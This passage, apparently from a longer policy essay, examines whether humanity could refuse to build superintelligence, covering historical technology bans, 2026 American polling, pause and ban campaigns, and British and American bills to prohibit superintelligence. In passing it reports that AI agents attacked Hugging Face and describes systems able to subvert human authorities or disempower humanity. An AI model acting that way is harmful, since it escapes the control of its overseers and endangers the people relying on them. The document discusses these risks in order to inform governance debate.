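Even so, some laboratories have said they aim to build a living mirror cell, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a report by the research organisation RAND. The RAND researchers warn that someone might build one because they reject the evidence of danger, think they can contain the organism, or want a weapon they wrongly believe they can control. The researchers want the United States to work with China and other scientific powers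 on prevention now, since waiting until the first successful experiment could be too late.

Nobody has broken the restraint on mirror life in its first two years, but nobody has been able to. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might develop it in ten to 30 years. In terms of Chalmers's principle, people still lack the capacity, so their motives haven't really been tested yet.

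### Nuclear weapons

People who think dangerous technologies are inevitable usually point to the atomic bomb. The United States set out to build one because it feared Germany would do so first, and continued after Germany surrendered. After the war, the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

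*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what AI researchers have learned from this history. Many take the plan's failure as a warning, and some conclude that a rival will not consider an agreement fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Amodei's proposal to slow down while preserving the American lead is open to that objection. Others are somewhat encouraged that governments seriously considered such a radical plan. A powerful new technology may briefly make ambitious agreements politically possible, even if most fail.

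Later efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading were more successful. Maas notes that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own, so about 70 percent of the programmes ended without producing a weapon. Sandberg attributes this partly to the rare materials and specialised equipment a bomb requires, but mainly to political pressure.

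A 70 percent success rate is very good if the aim is to have fewer nuclear powers. Preventing superintelligence requires a higher rate, because one builder could be enough to make the refusal fail. The relevant comparison is with the first atomic bomb in 1945, which nobody prevented.

### Which cases count

Some of these technologies may have been poor investments. Petrol cars probably displaced early electric ones because batteries were so limited, although Maas mentions another explanation, that buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine. Even in AI Impacts' cases, the benefits to society were often far larger than what any one company or government could have collected. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A country that cooled the planet would pay the full cost and share the benefit with everyone else, while a company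 that sells AI collects a good part of its value.

Technologies developed in secret also distort the record. For years, a count of countries that had given up biological weapons would have wrongly included the Soviet Union. A small private team that cloned a child might also have kept quiet to protect the child and avoid prosecution.

Maas identifies a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that armies built but mostly forget the ones they planned and then dropped. People also tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked, so they don't count dropping it as restraint.

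No one knows how large either error is, and no one has a list of all the technologies that were possible and profitable at a given time, so the historical cases can't show how often people refuse such technologies. They do refute Grove's claim that people will do whatever they can, at least on any timescale short enough to test.

### How long the restraint lasted

If AI would otherwise arrive around 2100, a refusal to build it would have to last about three centuries to defeat Chalmers's forecast. None of these cases is old enough to show that a refusal can last that long.

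| Restraint | Began | Length by late 2026 | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons convention | 1972 | 54 years | Soviet programme, until about 1992 |
| Recombinant DNA pause | 1974 | Seven months, ended in 1975 | None |
| Human cloning | 1997 | 29 years | None confirmed |
| Heritable gene editing | 2015 | 11 years | Births announced in 2018 |
| Mirror life | 2024 | Two years | None, but nobody can build it yet |

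The recombinant DNA pause and the taboo on geoengineering research were only delays. The biological weapons convention has lasted longest, but one of its most important members did not comply with it. Human cloning is the only case in which people probably had the capacity for years and apparently nobody used it.

A rule of thumb from the physicist J. Richard Gott gives a rough idea of how far to extrapolate from that. If the present is a random moment in a thing's lifetime, then something that has lasted t years will last at least s more with probability

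t / (t + s)

The restraint on cloning therefore has about a 10 percent chance of lasting 300 years. If the count starts in 2013, when cloning a person became more clearly feasible, the chance is about 4 percent. The rule ignores everything specific to cloning, including the low demand for it, so these figures mainly show that a few decades provide only weak evidence.

Older examples don't help much. Maas cites a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, but it applied to only one country and would still fall short of three centuries. Sandberg examined accounts of an Ottoman ban on printing and Chinese bans on overseas trade, and found the length and effect of these bans highly debatable.

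### How AI compares

The table compares the cases on five features that might explain why people held back. The entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Value to the builder | Visibility | Capable actors | Substitutes | Moral revulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Low | Low before a birth | Perhaps dozens of teams | Other fertility treatment | Strong |
| Heritable gene editing | Moderate | Low before a birth | Many laboratories | Embryo screening, for many diseases | Strong |
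| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Low | Many states | Other weapons | Strong |
| Recombinant DNA | High | Low | Few at first, then many | Few | Limited |
| Mirror life | Low | Low | None yet | Mirror-image molecules | Strong among scientists |
| Nuclear weapons | High | High | One in 1945, more later | None of equal power | Mostly after 1945 |
| Superintelligence | Very high if controllable | High for now | None yet, but about five leading developers | Less capable AI | Uncertain |

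People went ahead with the two technologies that were most valuable to their builders, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA. Restraint held best where people gave up little and could meet most of the same needs in another way. Superintelligence could be worth more to its builder than any of these technologies, which makes refusal less likely. But less capable AI would be a much better substitute for it than anything that could have replaced the atomic bomb in 1945. A government that wanted a refusal to last would have good reason to keep those systems widely available.

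The other difficulty with value is that AI can make money throughout its development. Maas observes that projects were easier to abandon when they took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing to sell along the way. A half-finished nuclear aircraft earned nothing, whereas an AI model that falls far short of superintelligence can earn billions of dollars, which its developer can spend on the next model.

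The visibility of AI development and the number of actors involved make restraint look more feasible for now. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can decide on a ban and enforce it. Today's leading models need such facilities, though more than one government would have to agree. Large data centres also have many innocent uses, which is why *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that an AI halt would require more monitoring than other technologies have. If cheaper methods eventually made the facilities unnecessary, AI would resemble the encryption software that the US government failed to contain in the 1990s.

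Moral revulsion can restrain even people who would profit from ignoring it. AI Impacts suggests that if Pfizer had defied medical ethics by infecting volunteers with covid, it would have faced worse than a fine and might not have survived. Memorable disasters help sustain such norms. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, still cite Fukushima. The taboo on geoengineering research, by contrast, depended on a small scientific community at an early stage. AI is past that stage, and many researchers have built their careers on it. A norm against superintelligence would also have to distinguish it from AI products that hundreds of millions of people already use and like.

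## What the public says it wants

Chalmers thought most humans might become disinclined to build AI or AI+ as the singularity approached. Americans seem to be moving that way. Most think AI is developing too fast, and a majority of voters oppose building superintelligence. But few want AI development to stop altogether, and pollsters rarely ask whether people would still object to superintelligence if someone showed it to be safe.

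### The polls of autumn 2026

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled American adults from 24 to 28 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

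People who think AI is developing too fast may still want it eventually. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. CBS News and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,051 people from 16 to 18 September.

From 24 to 27 September, Quinnipiac University offered 1,202 adults more precise choices. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad, 30 percent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, and 47 percent wanted to slow it for the same purpose. Another 14 percent preferred the current pace, and 5 percent wanted to go faster. These four answers cover 96 percent of respondents, and none of them is a permanent halt. Quinnipiac University (2026) says it funds all its polls itself.

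Two other September polls dealt more directly with refusing to build superintelligence. In one, Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked 1,000 registered voters about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

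Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among Republicans.

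Both firms published these results under their own names, and it is unclear whether an outside client paid for either poll. Bryson Gillette conducted an earlier survey, in 2025, for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. A sponsor with a stake in the result can influence which questions a pollster asks and which answers it publicises, though that doesn't make the result false.

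### Slowing, pausing and never building

People who want AI to slow down, or to pause until it is safe, may not want a refusal that lasts for centuries, but pollsters often group these positions together. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted for the Future of Life Institute from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The institute's headline figure of 64 percent combines people who thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable with people who thought nobody should ever develop it. Chalmers's forecast could still come true if humanity acted on the first view, but not if it acted on the second.

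The question about the Sanders–Casar bill has a similar problem. It combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so someone who strongly wanted the pause but had doubts about the ban could easily have said yes. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to artificial minds, asked about a ban by itself in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, 63 percent of Americans supported banning AI smarter than humans. That suggests most of the bill's support doesn't depend on the pause, though people who approve of a ban in a survey may not have considered how long it would last.

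Their answers also depend on what else they can choose. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute, a think tank that favours more regulation, had them choose between pairs of policies:

| First option | Second option | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
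| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| Temporary ban | No regulation | 63% | 17% |

The answers are consistent. Most voters prefer standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. An opponent of the ban could accurately quote the second row, and a supporter the third. The institute found the same effect when it asked about local data centres. Support for a ban was 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38 percent when the alternative had mandatory safeguards. The wording of the ban was the same both times, so a third of its support depended on the lack of a safer alternative.

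The second row probably makes standards look more popular than they would be in practice. The survey described them as measures to prevent AI from creating biological weapons or escaping human control. If standards reliably did that, there would be much less reason for a ban. But 61 percent of Bryson Gillette's respondents doubted that people would keep much control over superintelligence. A fairer question would give voters an estimate of how likely the standards are to fail.

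The AI Policy Institute also found that 82 percent of voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it. This figure is higher than any for a ban, but the support is conditional, and some people tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement. The same voters could support construction once a company convincingly demonstrated control, and they might disagree with the company's critics about what counts as convincing.

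### What people think they are opposing

The word "superintelligence" has become less clear since the Trump administration began using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. A voter who has picked up that usage might think a ban on superintelligence would take away chatbots, and another might say they oppose superintelligence because they dislike chatbots. Bryson Gillette avoided some of this confusion by defining the term, although its definition is closer to Chalmers's AI+ than to AI++.

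Definitions of superintelligence can also include the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill defines it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Hardly anyone would want to legalise a machine that could destroy humanity, but people who hear only the first half might imagine something like a very good scientist.

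The best sign that people distinguish superintelligence from ordinary AI comes from Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation by a political research firm that tests messages for Democrats. Respondents were almost evenly divided about the future development of AI, with 44 percent optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic. But 69 percent expected mostly harmful results if AI became more intelligent than humans, while only 17 percent expected mostly beneficial ones.

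Small changes in wording still matter a great deal. Blue Rose also asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, and only 18 percent were optimistic, while 39 percent were pessimistic and 29 percent were unsure. An argument about humanity's wishes should not rest on a few percentage points in any one poll.

### How stable these views are

Several pollsters asked about the speed of AI during 2026, including Fox News (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*), Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov (2026), which ran two surveys a few weeks apart. The table shows their results beside those of Blue Rose and AP-NORC. Fox asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, while the others asked about its development or advance.

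| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Early in the year | About 60% | About 30% | 6% |
| Blue Rose Research | Early in the year | 57% | 26% | 2% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | Not given | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

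In July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Neither event had an obvious effect on these figures, but concern could have risen or fallen without these polls showing it, because the comparison between them is rough. Sixteen percent of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly all of AP-NORC's chose one of the three answers. Excluding those who were unsure, 75 percent of Pew's respondents and 65 percent of AP-NORC's thought AI was advancing too quickly.

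Questions that a pollster repeats word for word are a better guide. Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether they are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and then stayed about the same, at 50 percent in 2025. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

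American opinion has favoured slowing AI development for at least three years, while companies have built much more capable models. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, 72 percent wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

Public opinion could still split along party lines. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans agreed. By then, President Trump had strongly opposed slowing AI, and some Republicans may have followed him, though two polls with different methods can't establish that. A ban supported by only one party would be at risk whenever the other won an election.

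A refusal has to outlast the people who begin it, so the views of the young also matter. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73 percent of those aged 65 and over. These findings could both be true, because the institute asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and young people may feel more of both than their elders do.

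### China and other countries

All these polls are American, but a refusal also has to hold in China. People there appear to be much happier with AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese respondents came from an online panel, which tends to represent educated city dwellers better than the whole country. Ipsos also asked about products rather than superintelligence, and the American answers to Blue Rose show that people can judge superintelligence quite differently from the AI they know.

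Even a reliable poll of the Chinese public on superintelligence would be a weaker guide to China's future conduct than a similar American poll is to America's. The Chinese Communist Party can forbid a technology without winning an election, and can develop one that most people dislike. It doesn't always ignore public anger, and it abandoned its strict covid controls soon after protests in late 2022. But it can also influence what people hear about AI. Whether China refuses to build superintelligence depends most on the opinions of the Party's leaders, which surveys don't measure.

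Americans are unusually worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about it, as high a share as in any country surveyed, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. Pew did not survey China. Opposition to superintelligence exists elsewhere too. In a January 2025 YouGov poll, 60 percent of British adults favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants such a ban, paid for the poll.

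People in most countries have more immediate worries than superintelligence. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas, finds that the public's main priorities are the economy, work, governance and safety.

### How much the issue matters to voters

Voters sound alarmed about AI when pollsters ask about it on its own. Balara (2026) reports for Fox News, in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, that 40 percent considered federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37 percent very urgent. But when Blue Rose compared 39 issues, AI ranked only 29th, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

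*Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a July survey of 1,000 registered voters by the polling firm GBAO and Third Way, a centrist think tank. The voters' greatest concern was online predators who target children, and they also worried about scams and the misuse of personal data. The pace of AI development ranked in the bottom half of their concerns. A politician could respond to most of these worries by regulating chatbots and deepfakes, without restricting superintelligence.

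Data centres get more attention. Choi Won-jin of the Korean news agency Newspim reports that Quinnipiac found 72 percent of Americans opposed to a new one in their area, up from 65 percent in March. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in exit polls for the November midterm elections called data centres a major factor, but that the economy was voters' top issue, followed by the state of democracy.

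Opponents of data centres mostly object to the effects on the local environment and resources. If they blocked enough construction, they would slow AI development without intending to prevent superintelligence. But they might be satisfied if a company paid for its own power station or built in another state, and neither would reduce the danger from the AI.

### What people would give up

Voters are generally willing to give up some speed or leadership in AI for the sake of safety. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81 percent put safety ahead of leading in innovation. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development.

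These questions don't mention anything respondents would have to give up themselves. In Jones's model, discussed earlier, longer lives were the best reason to risk building superintelligence, and in the Third Way survey 81 percent of voters thought AI was likely to speed up research and bring medical breakthroughs. People might answer very differently if asked whether they would give up a possible cure for cancer than if asked whether technology companies should slow down. Their answer would depend on whether they believed less capable AI could find the cure instead.

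The desire to keep up with China is common but fairly weak. Quinnipiac found that 69 percent considered it important for the United States to keep competing with China in AI. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly less than half rated this extremely or very important, while about eight in ten gave human control that rating. Competition with China was last on Whittaker's list of concerns.

Many voters may want their country to stop only if China stops too, as in the stag hunt described earlier. Others would prefer to stop first, or to win the race. A government negotiating a treaty would need to know how large each group is. The general questions about competition can't separate them, but a pollster could by asking voters twice whether their country should stop, once assuming a verified Chinese halt and once assuming none.

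Meanwhile, people are using AI more. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who used it daily for personal activities rose from 14 to 21 percent, and the share who never did so fell from 51 to 38 percent, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same combination of growing use and worsening opinions.

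Familiarity might eventually weaken the opposition. In the Third Way survey, 55 percent of daily users had a favourable view of AI, compared with 31 percent of all voters. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, so this doesn't prove that use changes minds. When Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked in February and March about AI's effects, even heavy users gave more negative answers (34 percent) than positive ones (23 percent). Only 3 percent of daily users in the Third Way survey thought AI needed no regulation.

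A person can use a chatbot every day and oppose superintelligence without contradiction, since a ban on superintelligence could leave the chatbot in place. But their subscription helps pay for the next model and adds to the commercial motive to build more capable ones, even if they would vote to limit that development.

### From majority opinion to law

Popular policies often fail to become law. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. Even when about 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43 percent of the time. Once they took account of what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted, the preferences of average citizens made almost no difference to whether a change was adopted.

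Other researchers dispute that the average citizen has so little influence. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 percent of proposals, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government followed. On the remaining proposals, the rich won only slightly more often. At the state level, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012) that policies matched majority opinion only about half the time.

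A ban on superintelligence has some of the features that make failure more likely. It would change current policy, many rich people and companies have a financial interest in preventing it, and most voters care more about other things. The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even Democrats who may run for president in 2028 have avoided the idea of halting AI. When Axios asked about it for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment, while Representative Ro Khanna said he supported a pause on building data centres in three states.

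Voters also don't agree on who should act. In AP-NORC's poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI. Fox News found that 63 percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has changed little since 2023. Opponents of a ban could appeal to this distrust even among people who fear superintelligence, because a ban would give the federal government more power over AI.

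However, the elite is less united on this issue than on many others. Amodei and Altman have both called for binding rules, and the public distrusts AI executives who ask to regulate themselves. If an accident made superintelligence the main issue of an election, politicians could appeal to an existing majority. A ban would also become easier to defend once it was law, because the inertia that had made it hard to adopt would then make it hard to repeal.

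### The public and the people who build

Most people could not build superintelligence even if they wanted to, so their disinclination matters only if it leads to active prevention or discourages builders in some other way, for example by driving away investors and recruits.

Some people who build AI share the public's fears. The Los Angeles Times reports that several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games", and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who expects the current path to end in catastrophe. These endorsements don't show how common such views are among their colleagues.

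Fearing superintelligence also doesn't always make people unwilling to work on AI. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He may stay at the company to reduce that danger by making AI safer. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". A company can usually replace one researcher who leaves, and if the most worried employees leave first, those who remain will be more willing to continue.

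Employees could stop a project by refusing to work on it only if enough of them had scarce skills and acted together. Those who endorsed the bill while keeping their jobs are asking instead for a law that would also bind their colleagues and competitors. Until such a law exists, their work can still help to build superintelligence, even though they may be disinclined to see it built.

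## The pause campaigns of 2023 to 2026 and their results

Campaigners have been asking for such a law, or for a voluntary halt, since March 2023. At first they asked AI companies to stop for six months. By late 2026, some of them wanted governments to ban superintelligence permanently, and lawmakers in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to do so. No general halt has followed. Most of the campaigns have asked for a delay until some condition was met, which would be consistent with Chalmers's forecast even if everyone complied.

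### The letter of March 2023

A week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. They warned of propaganda, mass automation of jobs and loss of control over AI, and wanted independent audits before large training runs.

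The laboratories did not pause. A year later, the institute acknowledged that companies had made "vast investments" in infrastructure for still larger systems. Musk launched his own AI company within months of signing. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If so, the pause might at first have changed little for OpenAI.

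Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought the letter's six-month pause was too little. He wanted an indefinite one, because he feared that solving the alignment problem might take several decades. In March 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited the letter as a precedent in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, on his proposal to stop building new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Senate referred the bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), to its commerce committee.

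### The protest groups

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its members want to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems, at least until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. They also want an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. They began with a small protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. When governments at the 2023 summit in Bletchley Park acknowledged that AI could cause a catastrophe, Meindertsma called it a small first step and asked for binding treaties. A year after the Brussels protest, PauseAI held protests in 13 countries before an AI summit in Seoul.

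Stop AI, which activists formed in California in 2024, wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence permanently. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* describes a demonstration in February 2025 at which police arrested three people for alleged trespassing. One protester said developers had no proof that a smarter-than-human system would "stay safe forever" and should never build one without it. This argument makes even a permanent ban conditional on the lack of such a proof, though proving safety for all future time is so demanding that nobody may ever do it.

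Some members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In late 2025, the group expelled a co-founder after one of its leaders accused the co-founder of punching him. It then warned OpenAI and the police that the co-founder might attack the company. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack took place.

Stop the AI Race made a more modest demand, which fits the stag hunt described earlier. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), it wanted the head of every major AI laboratory to promise to pause developing frontier models if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. No laboratory would have to pause until all of them had made the promise. The promise would also reveal which developers build only because their rivals do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries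 joined, and Amodei said in February that he favoured trying to slow down on similar terms. Neither made the formal commitment that the protesters wanted.

The group's founder, former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, has organised four rounds of protests. The turnout figures come from Financial Express, Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) and La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.

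| Date in 2026 | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| March | Nearly 200 in San Francisco | Laboratories promise to pause if all the others do |
| 11 July | About 400 in San Francisco | The same |
| 17 September | Dozens in San Francisco | A pause until there are stronger safeguards and international rules |
| 14 November | About 150 in San Francisco and 100 in Paris, with rallies in some 20 cities | A US–China treaty banning superintelligence |

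Turnout in San Francisco fell by more than half between July and November, although the attack on Hugging Face became public during that time. The movement had spread to more cities by then, but it drew only hundreds of marchers, while millions of people tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»* quotes Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student who was not discouraged. She compared the protesters to people whispering, who can make a lot of noise if they keep whispering together.

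The change in the protesters' demand matters more than the turnout. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at the November rally, explained that if Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if the United States alone slowed down, China would. The protesters therefore addressed their demand to Trump and Xi, who were about to meet in Shenzhen. At the meeting, the two leaders discussed human control of military AI but announced no treaty on superintelligence.

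### From a pause to a prohibition

Several November placards carried the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published in September 2025. If one builder anywhere is enough to kill everyone, as the title claims, a halt that binds only the leading companies, or only one country, protects nobody. MIRI's draft treaty, which limits chips, training and research, follows from the same premise. La Nación reports that in May 2026 MIRI published a draft agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that Soares joined the November rally in Washington.

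A month after the book, the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition instead of a pause. The signatories came from opposing political camps and included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The British peer Lord Hunt summarises their conditions for lifting the prohibition in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*: a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support.

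By the definitions used here, this is a pause, since it ends when its conditions are met. But the second condition could make it a long one. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could reject it, for religious reasons or out of attachment to human work, for example. A prohibition that depended only on safety would end as soon as researchers solved the technical problem.

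People inside the industry asked for less. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Amodei gave his first essay on slowing down almost the same title. Someone can want a slower pace and still expect to build superintelligence, as Amodei does.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, rejects pacing for that reason. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction, and that only a worldwide ban on superintelligence would reduce it. He does not want to restrict AI in general, which he considers vital for defence, science and the economy. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* adds the premise missing from his argument, that no known or foreseeable method would let people keep control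 of systems vastly more capable than themselves, and that AI is improving much faster than research into controlling it.

Miotti overstates his case. If safety depends on preparation, slower development leaves more time to prepare and to pass the ban he wants. He is right only if control is impossible at any speed, or so difficult that a few extra years would make no difference. People who disagree about whether to slow development or prohibit it mostly disagree about how difficult control is.

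ControlAI has lobbied legislators individually. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. By its own account, this work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 British parliamentarians had signed the group's statement by 5 May 2026, almost all of them after unsolicited approaches. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster (about one in 15 MPs and peers) and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

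ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Britain describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security but asks only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and not all of its signatories endorsed a ban. Its *Campaign Statement* for Canada asks the government to negotiate an international regime, with verification, to prohibit superintelligence. More than 30 Canadian MPs and senators supported it, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*.

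### Bills to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced what Miotti calls the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban developing, deploying and operating superintelligence, let the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" needed to build it, and commit Britain to seeking an international ban.

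The bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. A narrow system that was excellent at hacking but poor at everything else might qualify, so the bill could catch some of the self-amplifying systems that a ban on general intelligence would miss. But inspectors would find it hard to establish that a system had this ability before the system used it.

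*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. A bill from an individual member rarely becomes law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would make little progress after its second reading, which the Commons had scheduled for 13 November. Even if passed, the bill would directly affect only one of the leading developers, Google DeepMind, which is based in London and whose American parent could move the work elsewhere.

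The American bill would reach far more of them. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It has four main parts:

- It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence.
- It would pause the development of advanced AI until a regulator had set safety rules and begun to review models.
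- It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, at cabinet level, to monitor frontier systems, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- It would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through treaties, work with allies and export controls.

People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

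The bill's definition of superintelligence changed in the three weeks between its announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have banned AI in Chalmers's sense, and perhaps some models already on sale. The press release for the finished bill, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity.

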